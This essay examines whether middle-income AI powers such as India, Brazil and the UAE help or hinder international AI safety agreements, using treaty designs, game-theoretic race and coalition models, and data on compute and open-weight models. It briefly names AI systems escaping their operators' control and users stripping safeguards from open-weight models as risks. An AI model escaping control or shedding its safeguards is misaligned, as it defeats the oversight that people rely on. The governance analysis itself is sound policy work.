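# Middle-income countries as AI powers and their effect on safety coordination

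## The countries in question and what a safety agreement would ask of them

The most capable AI models come mostly from companies in the United States and China. Other countries buy these models, regulate them and deal with their effects. A growing number of governments also want data centres on their own soil, models that work in their own languages, and engineers who stay in the country. Prominent examples outside the two leaders and their long-standing rich allies are India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. These countries, and others in the same position, are the emerging AI powers. Most of them do business with both the United States and China and try not to commit fully to either.

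Governments have started to negotiate over severe risks from advanced AI, such as its use in building biological weapons or attacking computer networks, and systems that escape their operators' control. A safety agreement is a commitment between states to reduce such risks, whether or not it is legally binding. As long as only two states can build the most dangerous systems, those two could in principle reach an agreement on their own. As more states gain chips, expertise and bargaining power, negotiators have to include more of them, and specialists disagree about whether that makes agreement easier or harder.

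### Middle-income, middle power, non-aligned

Writers use these labels for the emerging AI powers almost interchangeably, but they pick out different countries.

"Middle-income" is a World Bank classification based on gross national income per person and updated each July. For the year to June 2027, the lower-middle band runs from $1,176 to $4,635 and the upper-middle band from $4,636 to $14,375, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). The World Bank lists India and Nigeria as lower-middle-income, Brazil, Indonesia and China as upper-middle-income, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia as high-income. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that the latest update moved six countries, none of them among these. One of the six, Jordan, moved largely because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found the economy nearly 10% bigger than they had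 thought. A country's income band roughly indicates what its government can afford, but very little about what it can do with AI.

A middle power is a state with real weight in its region or in negotiations but without a superpower's resources. Scholars of international relations have never settled on a definition, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Writers on AI often use the term more narrowly for the most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues drop the wealth requirement and define an AI middle power as any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has influence through its market, its region or its rule-making. Their sample therefore includes Nigeria and India as well as France, Japan and Switzerland. It leaves out Indonesia and Saudi Arabia,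 which seem to fit the definition. The team chose its cases partly for regional spread and partly for the languages its members could read.

A non-aligned state avoids binding itself to one great power and deals with several. The term dates from the Cold War, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which held its first summit in 1961, still exists. But membership does not reliably predict behaviour. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are members and rely heavily on the United States for defence. Brazil has only been an observer, yet it guards its independence from the United States about as carefully as India does.

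| Country | World Bank income band | AI middle power | Non-Aligned Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Lower-middle | Yes | Member |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | Yes | Member |
| Brazil | Upper-middle | Yes | Observer |
| Indonesia | Upper-middle | Fits the definition, outside the sample | Member |
| UAE | High | Yes | Member |
| Saudi Arabia | High | Fits the definition, outside the sample | Member |

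Because of this mismatch, a study of "middle powers" may mostly describe Canada and Germany, and its findings may not apply to Nigeria. Sri Lanka, which the World Bank has just moved into the upper-middle band, is middle-income and a member of the movement but has little weight in AI.

### Frontier models, compute and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term in roughly that sense. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also defines the frontier by capability, and sets no threshold for size or computing power because the boundary keeps moving. Legislators tend to prefer numerical thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25.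 Schwab and colleagues use California's threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer, and they judge that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fall below it.

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its reference, at about 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to perform 10^24 operations and two centuries to perform 10^26. Frontier training therefore takes thousands of chips working together and a large power supply. Installations of that size are hard to hide, which is why many proposals for controlling AI rely on counting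 chips. Compute also runs finished models, so a data centre in Mumbai or Abu Dhabi could serve a frontier model to millions of people even if it never trains one.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run. Users can also modify the model, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Open-weight models offer an attractive route to independence for governments that cannot train a frontier model. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. For a safety agreement, open weights mean that serious misuse can start in a country that has trained no models.

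### Four levels of commitment

Suppose a country has data centres, millions of users and a vote at the United Nations, but no frontier developer. How much a safety agreement would burden it depends on which of four things the agreement requires.

The least demanding request is to share information. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), available on the Dutch government's site Government.nl, is a recent example. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026, committing themselves to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning, among other things. The signatories include Bahrain and Sierra Leone but none of the six countries in the table. To take part, a country would need an office that receives reports, a way of classifying incidents that matches everyone else's, and some duty on firms that run or use models to report incidents. These countries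 have nothing to report about training, but they can observe how models affect their banks and hospitals and how criminals use them.

Joint testing would require more of these countries. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies that evaluate AI systems. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ten members, of which Kenya is the only developing country. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise that examined how well models keep to safety rules in different languages. Another exercise, on AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves, also included Kenya, according to AISI. A new member would need trained staff, compute, and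 access to models, which only their developers can grant. In return, it could provide testers the leading laboratories are short of, such as speakers of Hausa or Bahasa Indonesia. Legal authority is scarcer than skill. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the authority to act on its findings, and that no jurisdiction they mapped outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

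A ban can forbid a use (such as covert mass surveillance), a capability (such as giving real help to someone building a chemical weapon), or an outcome, whatever the system's design. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal, asks governments to ban the most dangerous uses and behaviours. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, an older treaty that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, forbids both using such weapons and transferring them to anyone else. Any country with police and courts can enforce a ban on a use. A ban on a capability is harder to enforce, because someone has to test the model before release, and the model usually comes from abroad. The country could still refuse to host a forbidden model in its data centres if it could recognise one. Schwab and colleagues found that existing prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what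 the system can do.

Limits on training are the heaviest commitment. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and allow clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips only in monitored facilities. Even a country that had never come near the frontier would have to declare its chips, move them into approved sites and admit inspectors. It would initially have no seat on the treaty's executive council, which would consist of the United States and China.

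Everything at this level depends on verification, which means checking that the other parties keep the agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, report that many of the ideal technical methods do not exist yet, but that physical inspection of data centres can often be used instead. However, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the Soviet Union resisted inspections in Cold War arms control, and that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against checks on biological weapons, for fear of losing trade secrets. In a state that hosts foreign-owned data centres, the government could object to inspections on grounds of sovereignty while the owners object on grounds of confidentiality.

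The damage from one country's absence also grows with the level. If Indonesia stays out of an information-sharing scheme, the members lose only Indonesia's reports, but a state with enough chips that stays out of a limit on training may defeat the limit's purpose. A hold-out is a state that stays outside an agreement whose success depends partly on it. Members can try to win it over with a side payment, meaning money, technology or access in return for joining. Scher and colleagues suggest security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions as a fallback.

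### Two opposed hypotheses

The optimistic hypothesis is that middle-income countries would make a safety agreement more legitimate. Rules written only by the United States, China and a few rich countries look to everyone else like a cartel's attempt to protect its lead, and that charge is weaker if India or Brazil signs. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* goes further, arguing that the two superpowers have chosen national advantage over cooperation, so middle powers must now build the safety frameworks. A panel at the AI summit in New Delhi, summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, also stressed the role of middle-power and "global-majority" states.

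Capability would turn that standing into influence. A government with a large market or plentiful electricity can require a developer to submit to testing before it sells or builds there. If the government has trained evaluators, it can check the results itself. And if neither superpower trusts the other's inspectors, both might accept engineers from a third country, provided those engineers have the expertise to understand what they inspect. Schwab and colleagues take a modest version of this view. They argue that AI middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, but can build the operational machinery around such treaties. The claim that capability brings bargaining power is the most doubtful part of the case. Brookings, the American think tank, compares more than $700 billion of expected capital spending by five US technology companies in 2026 with national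 projects in the low billions, and doubts that such projects will change much unless countries combine them.

On the pessimistic hypothesis, every newly capable state is one more potential hold-out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a compute limit signed by NATO's members and China, which leaves out all six countries in the table. A non-signatory that was far behind then acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit. Finke estimates that building the necessary data centre would take between four months, the fastest so far, and twelve, the fastest now planned for a gigawatt-scale site. The signatories would have about that long to respond, so Finke recommends letting them leave the treaty at four months' notice. A developer facing strict rules at home could also move its work to a willing host, and it would have more hosts to choose from if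 more countries had power, land and chips.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) advocate strict limits on AI, but they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If the US and China both paused without global enforcement, they expect the next competitor would catch up, probably within a couple of years. MIRI argues that an agreement can still hold without every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services can deter the rest. That deterrence depends on the coalition keeping control of these resources, and emerging AI powers are trying to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers of them.

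The pessimists also worry about rival institutions. Chatham House names two groupings that already compete, the American-led Pax Silica and China's WAICO, and cites a UN scientific panel's count of more than 40 types of AI governance instrument. States with their own AI capacity can found more bodies or play the existing ones off against each other.

The two sides disagree largely because they mean different things by capability. The pessimists are mostly thinking of chips, and the optimists of people and institutions. A Gulf state can acquire chips without evaluators by hosting a foreign company's data centre, while Kenya has joined the testing network without anything like a frontier-scale cluster. Both hypotheses could be right, since they also apply to different levels of commitment. A skilled newcomer is most useful for testing, while a well-equipped country that refuses to join does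 most harm to limits on training.

### Measures of strengthening and fragmentation

The simplest measure is who joins. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, lists leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The list includes the UAE's foreign minister but nobody from India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia, and neither superpower has signed. A count of signatories would miss these absences, so it also matters whether the states that could spoil the agreement by staying out have signed.

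The strength of a promise depends on its level of commitment, the precision of its wording and how firmly it binds in law. The Paris declaration contains firm-sounding commitments, but its signatories agreed only that it would be worth exploring whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, judged that the text lacks force.

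Some promises are easier to check than others. The Paris signatories agreed to create a public repository of evaluation material, and in a year or two anyone will be able to see whether it exists. A promise to refrain from a large training run is harder to check, because without verification outsiders may be unable to tell whether a state is complying or hiding the run.

Speed matters because the technology keeps advancing while countries negotiate. The testing network dates from 2024 and completed its first guide to best practice in 2026. Although two years is quick for diplomacy, it is slow compared with Finke's four-month data centre.

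The last measure is whether institutions duplicate or contradict one another. Duplication wastes scarce staff time, as when a developer has to certify the same model twice. Contradiction does more harm because developers could choose whichever rules are looser. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but does not count as a frontier model under California law. If rival blocs of states set such different thresholds, a developer could move to the more lenient bloc. Having several institutions is not a problem in itself, since they can work well together if they divide the work or accept each other's tests.

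Emerging AI powers strengthen safety agreements to the extent that their growing capability brings in more of the relevant states, makes commitments more demanding, improves compliance, speeds up negotiation or makes institutions more compatible. They fragment the effort to the extent that it does the reverse. Judging this means comparing what these states do with what they would have done with less capability, which nobody can observe directly. Improving one measure can also worsen another. If a pact dropped its testing clause to get Indonesia to sign, it would gain a member but lose much of its substance, and there is no agreed way to weigh the two.

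## What formal models predict when more states become capable

Mathematical models offer one way round that problem, because a modeller can add a capable state, hold everything else fixed and work out what changes. But the modeller invents the states and chooses the rules by which they weigh advantages and disadvantages, so the results apply only as far as real governments resemble these invented states.

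### Self-enforcing treaties

No court or police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty or stay in it. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes that such treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) simplifies the argument so that it needs only arithmetic.

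Suppose that contributing to AI safety, for example by running a testing programme whose results anyone can use, costs a state 5 and gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of 2. A state that contributes alone loses 3, so none does. Two contributors would each lose 1, so a treaty between them is not worth having. Three contributors each receive 6 and come out 1 ahead. All three stay, because if one left, the other two would each lose 1 and stop contributing, and the one that left would end up with nothing. A fourth state already receives 6 without contributing. If it joined, its benefit would rise to 8, but it would keep only 3 after the cost of 5, so it stays out.

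| Contributing states | Net payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each state outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 (all) | 15 | – |

*Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2016) gives the general rule that the stable number of members is the smallest whole number at or above the cost divided by the benefit. Here, a cost of 5 and a benefit of 2 give 2.5, so three states sign. The formula does not include the total number of states, so whether ten or a hundred are capable, three contribute and the rest free-ride, meaning that they benefit without contributing.

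The example partly supports both optimists and pessimists about emerging AI powers. When only two states can contribute, no agreement is worth making. A third capable state makes one possible, but every capable state after that does better by staying out. With ten capable states, the three-member treaty produces a total gain of 45, compared with 150 if all ten contributed.

Barrett finds that states are least able to sustain cooperation when they need it most. If the benefit of each contribution falls from 2 to 0.6, nine of the ten states sign, but full cooperation is worth only 10 in total. A long list of signatories may therefore mean that the treaty requires little. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, adds that free-riding can persist even when every state has signed, because negotiators who insist on unanimity may settle for terms so weak that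 no state has a reason to leave.

The model still limits how many states can cooperate fully when they deal with each other repeatedly. They can threaten to stop contributing if one of them cheats, but carrying out the threat also hurts the punishers, and they lose more by suspending a treaty with more members. Past a certain size, they would rather renegotiate and overlook the offence. With the payoffs above, this version of the model also allows full cooperation among at most three states.

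FAO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, has published an account of a version of the model in which countries choose both whether to contribute and how much. In its example, too, three of ten countries sign, because a fourth would earn 5,600 as a member and 6,200 as an outsider. With other cost and benefit curves, the stable number of signatories ranges from none to all.

Small treaties of this kind are also fragile, since the loss of one member makes the others worse off than if they had never signed. McEvoy and Stranlund tested such bargains in laboratory experiments where subjects chose whether to join a coalition that would pay for a shared benefit. Profitable coalitions formed less often when the gap between members' and free-riders' earnings was larger. Some people seem willing to turn down a gain if others gain more by doing nothing, and a government such as Brazil's or Indonesia's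 might do the same.

### When one violator is enough

Contributions in Barrett's model add up, so a treaty with seven free-riders still does some good. But if one state lets a developer release an open-weight AI model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, restraint everywhere else does not undo the release. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would also threaten everyone wherever it was built.

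For such risks, safety depends on the chance that no state violates the agreement. Suppose each capable state complies with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all comply is then 0.90 for two states, 0.77 for five and 0.60 for ten. For ten states to be as safe as two, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.99. The risk also accumulates over time. If 0.95 is the probability for one year, two states have a 0.60 chance of going five years without a violation, the same chance that ten states have of going one year.

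Independence is a strong assumption, because governments watch one another and a suspected breach by one gives its rivals a reason to cheat too. Many of them also depend on the same few chip suppliers, so a failure of export controls could tempt several at once. These links make violations tend to occur together. If all ten states always complied or violated together, the chance of full compliance would be 0.95, the same as for a single state, though any failure would involve all ten. At the other extreme, if no two states ever violated in the same period, the chance would be 0.50. The chance of compliance would also differ between states. A country without a large cluster of chips cannot break a limit on training, so it adds to this risk only once it acquires one.

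The temptation to free-ride is weaker when a state's own violation would cause the disaster, because other states' restraint would not protect it. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* analyses the related case in which the smallest contribution sets the outcome for everyone. It finds that identical countries need no treaty, while countries that differ need one but fail to get it unless some compensate others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. These arguments depend on what governments believe about the danger. A government that thinks it is exaggerated would see a limit on training as a burden with no benefit, and each new capable state adds another government that has to be convinced.

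### More competitors in a race

Other models describe how competitors behave without a treaty. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters a lot in deciding who wins, and a team gains little by reducing safety.

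The effect of an extra team depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams always mean more danger or, where full safety is still affordable, no less. With μ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.
- If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up allows. Its safety level is that lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams tend to narrow the lead, and with the same settings the risk rises from 67% to 83%.
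- If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. When skill counts for little, extra teams still add danger. When it counts for a lot, a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the formula gives a risk of 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

These results do not carry over directly to states far behind the leaders. Each extra team in the model draws its capability from the same range as the others, so it is as likely as any of them to finish first. No emerging AI power has that chance today. The case where everyone's capability is known is the most useful here, because only the gap between first and second place matters. Suppose the two leaders stand at 1.0 and 0.6 and enmity is 1. The lead is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Adding a third state at 0.2 does not change the risk.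 If that state climbs to 0.8, it takes second place, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. A country far behind could still affect the gap indirectly, for instance by hosting data centres for the company in second place, but the model leaves this out.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, which complicates the case for agreements under which states share information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a later model, by Fudenberg and Koh, that partly reverses this finding. In it, two firms facing a common risk of disaster choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Competitors who are trying to stop may therefore need to know about each other's progress, even though that knowledge can be dangerous while they are racing. The same paper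 cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fragmenting an industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Both results concern firms, though the second would matter for states if national AI programmes drew talent and chips away from safety work.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus some fraction of its rival's. A state that slows down for safety therefore loses security if its rival continues, so both cut safety to the minimum. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) finds that how long a mutual pause between a leader and a follower could last depends heavily on computing power. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That help fades as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.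 A follower that was also six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from a secret advance would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

Chips also accumulate during the pause, which makes cheating quicker. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real country's position. Still, they suggest that a pause at the frontier would also slow the emerging AI powers while they rely on other people's ideas. This effect weakens as they build up their own chips and research.

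### Inspection and military secrets

Gan's model considers the resources that monitoring requires. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, focus instead on the secrets that inspectors learn. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants assurance that it has not. Inspections must be intrusive enough that they are likely to detect cheating, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection meets both conditions. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

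Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction kept other governments from believing the programmes had ended, and it contributed to the 2003 war. They found the same conflict in negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together the three arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries.

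Growing capability makes the conflict worse, because the faster a state could arm if it cheated, the more closely the others have to watch it. Inspections also have to be more intrusive when the forbidden item resembles a civilian one, as with AI chips, which can serve a bank's customers or carry out a prohibited training run. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easier where civilian firms own the facilities and a free press already reports on the country, and harder where the military runs them. By that reasoning, a commercial data centre in Brazil would be fairly easy to open to inspectors, while a national cluster that also served an army or an intelligence agency would not.

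Some deals avoid the difficulty because states can check compliance from outside. Limits on large warships worked between the wars because spies could count the ships. Large data centres are similarly hard to hide, but a satellite picture does not show what the chips inside are computing. The model also gives some support to using inspectors from third countries. Inspection is dangerous because a rival could use the information it reveals, and India would probably worry less about a Brazilian engineer than about a Chinese one.

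### Two designs for dealing with hold-outs

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is meant to include every capable state. The United States and China would lead, and Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow. Article I reserves for members any AI activity that is safe only under international supervision, along with the chips and factories it requires. Members must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent non-member states from developing superintelligence. Those measures start with export controls and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a project.

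Such a treaty makes staying out less attractive. In the worked example, once three states have signed, any further state loses 3 by joining, because it gives up 5 and gets back only 2 from its own contribution. If losing access to chips would leave an outsider more than 3 worse off, joining becomes the better choice and free-riding stops. Payments could have the same effect. Three founding members could give the other seven 3 each, at a cost of 7 per founder, and each founder would still keep 8 instead of the 1 it gets from a three-member treaty. The founders would then be tempted to stop paying. Barrett argues that getting rich countries to keep paying was the binding constraint in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which combined payments with trade restrictions.

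Threats work only if the members would carry them out. Export controls reduce chipmakers' sales, and disrupting a project in India, a nuclear-armed state that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would be far more dangerous. Control over chips may also become less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 10^23 in a little over two years. That is one reason the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. This restriction would affect universities in Bengaluru or São Paulo as well as the leading laboratories.

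Finke's July 2026 analysis assumes that some capable states stay outside the treaty and that members may be unable to stop them. The treaty then needs a withdrawal clause, and Finke treats an outsider catching up with members as the typical reason for using it. With the recommended four months' notice, a member that gave notice when the outsider started building a data centre would be free of the treaty's limit by the time the centre was ready to train models, even if it was built in record time. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in one dataset. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice.

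A party might still be able to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows withdrawal after an unforeseen fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the members would probably be an example. If no such state existed, Finke would recommend having no withdrawal clause.

The right to leave makes a treaty easier to sign, but here it also means that a hold-out could set off withdrawals by building a large enough data centre, even if it never trained a dangerous model. Each withdrawal would give the remaining members another reason to leave. The four-month figure assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent the growth of computing power elsewhere. Worldwide monitoring of chips, which the 2025 draft includes, would give them more warning.

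### What the models leave out

Most of these models have either two players or many identical ones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model of an AI race, acknowledges that the real one may include private actors and smaller states. Differences between countries matter a great deal here. Saudi Arabia can pay for chips while Nigeria mostly cannot, and neither has the same stake in a training limit as the United States.

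These models usually treat capability as a single number, so adding a hundred trained evaluators or a hundred thousand chips would simply raise it. This leaves out most of the optimistic hypothesis, since none of the models includes legitimacy, neutral inspectors or the leverage of a large market. The pessimistic hypothesis is easier to write down as a game, which may partly explain why the formal literature leans towards it.

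In these models, each state is also a single actor with fixed aims. In practice, a ministry of finance may want a foreign data centre that the ministry of defence distrusts, and the company that owns the chips may answer to another government. States also make deals that span unrelated issues. India might accept a limit on AI training in return for a defence agreement, but a model in which states bargain only over AI cannot represent such a deal.

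The payoffs are assumptions, since no one has measured the costs and benefits of an AI treaty for India or the UAE. If the ratio of cost to benefit were 20 instead of 2.5, the same formula would predict a stable treaty of twenty members instead of three.

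## Measurements of computing power, models and regulation across countries

The formal models treat capability as a single number, but researchers who measure real countries count chips, models, skilled people and money separately. The emerging AI powers are far behind the United States and China on each of these measures. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) says that those two countries have a large share of the world's top AI researchers, computing power and investment. The size of the gap is harder to establish because most people who compile the data are mainly interested in the leading countries.

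### Chips, models, people and money

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, used company announcements, news reports and other public documents to compile a list of 500 large AI computers from 2019 to early 2025. They estimated each machine's performance from the number and type of its chips. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for the rest of the world. They estimate that the list captures only 10% to 20% of global capacity, since companies rarely announce everything they install. The list also ends before most of the recent building in the Gulf, so the rest of the world's share may have grown.

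Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counts 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and one from Saudi Arabia. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and the UAE had none that year. The research group Epoch AI supplies the list and includes a model if, for example, it advanced the state of the art or drew many citations. A speech model for Hausa or Marathi could be left off the list even if it were useful to millions of people.

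The same report puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and a little over $1 billion in India. These figures cover investment in private AI companies but leave out government budgets and what large technology firms spend on their own data centres. They therefore miss much of what Gulf states spend and most of the American total. Brookings's figure of more than $700 billion for five US companies in 2026 is over six times the 2024 figure for the whole country.

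*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, is a common source on talent. It covers researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 47% had taken their first degree in China, 18% in the United States and 5% in India. But 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, and only about a fifth of those with first degrees from India had stayed there. The data are four years old, and conference papers are a poor guide to the supply of engineers who keep a large cluster running. Still, India's shortage of AI talent seems to come partly from a lack of jobs that would keep its researchers at home.

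### Who could train a frontier-scale model

Schwab and colleagues used outside estimates of training compute and found that no developer in the countries they sampled, including India, Brazil, Nigeria and the UAE, had reached California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. There is no sign that any developer in Saudi Arabia or Indonesia had reached it either.

A determined government could acquire the hardware for such a run. Chips reach perhaps 40% of their top speed during training. At that rate, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost just under $900 million, and the site would draw about 40 megawatts. The cost is in the range of the national projects that Brookings describes, though few of their budgets would go entirely to a single cluster.

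The last column of the table gives rough estimates of when each country could host such a run. They account for the size of projects already announced and assume that someone pays for the run and that the US government allows the chips to be exported.

| Country | Notable models, 2024 | Frontier developer | Main source of advanced chips | Earliest plausible run of 10^26 at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
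| United States | 40 | Yes | American designs, mostly made in Taiwan | Already done |
| China | 15 | Yes | Chinese designs and Nvidia | Now, or very soon |
| UAE | 0 | No | Nvidia | 2027 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | No | Nvidia and other American firms | 2027 or 2028 |
| India | 0 | No | Nvidia and other American firms | 2027 or 2028 |
| Brazil | 0 | No | Nvidia | 2028 or later |
| Indonesia | 0 | No | Nvidia | 2028 or later |
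| Nigeria | 0 | No | Nvidia, in small numbers | After 2030 |

The UAE comes first because the developers of a campus in Abu Dhabi planned to have its first 200 megawatts running in 2026, enough for about 140,000 H100s. India's public computing scheme passed 38,000 chips in 2025, but they belong to more than a dozen providers, and chips in separate buildings are much harder to use for one training run. Brazil and Indonesia could add computing power faster than the table suggests if a foreign company built there, because Finke estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale site quickly.

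A country that trained a model with 10^26 operations in 2028 would meet California's definition of a frontier developer but would still be far behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, and it has found that the compute used for leading models grows by four to five times a year.

For safety, however, a country's absolute computing power may matter more than its rank. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of algorithmic progress that cuts the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations in 2028 would achieve roughly what took 9 × 10^26 in 2026. The country ranked tenth could then train a model as dangerous as today's best, and a safety agreement that covered only the leading countries would not cover it.

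### Downloaded models

A country can avoid training its own model by downloading an open-weight one. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

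Both estimates compare publicly available models, so they exclude any that the leading laboratories have built but not released. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of a model whose developers prepared it for those tests. Even so, a lag of three to seven months is far shorter than the time any emerging AI power would need to train a comparable model itself.

Downloading a model's weights is free, but running the model costs money. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs 13 chips, and a service for millions of people needs many copies. Nigeria could afford the chips for one copy much more easily than the chips for such a service. The country also depends on developers continuing to publish weights. If Chinese companies stopped releasing them, users would keep the models they had, but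 those would soon fall behind.

Open weights make joint testing easier because an evaluator in Nairobi or Brasília can download and test a model without needing the developer to grant access. They also weaken any limit on training that the countries producing the weights have not joined. If India stayed outside a limit but mainly used Chinese models, China's participation would matter more than India's.

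### Owning, hosting and controlling chips

A country can also gain computing power quickly by letting a foreign company build the data centre, but statistics on where chips are located then become misleading. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes between the country where a data centre stands, the nationality of the company that runs it, and the nationality of the company that designed its chips. Only the United States and China come close to self-sufficiency on all three.

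When an American company owns a data centre full of Nvidia chips in a Gulf state, the state, the company and the US government each have some control over it. The Gulf state supplies the electricity, can inspect the building, and could send police to seize the site in a dispute. The company owns the chips and decides which customers may use them. The US government can attach conditions to the export licence. If the Gulf state seized the site, it would still need engineers, software updates and spare parts to train a model there.

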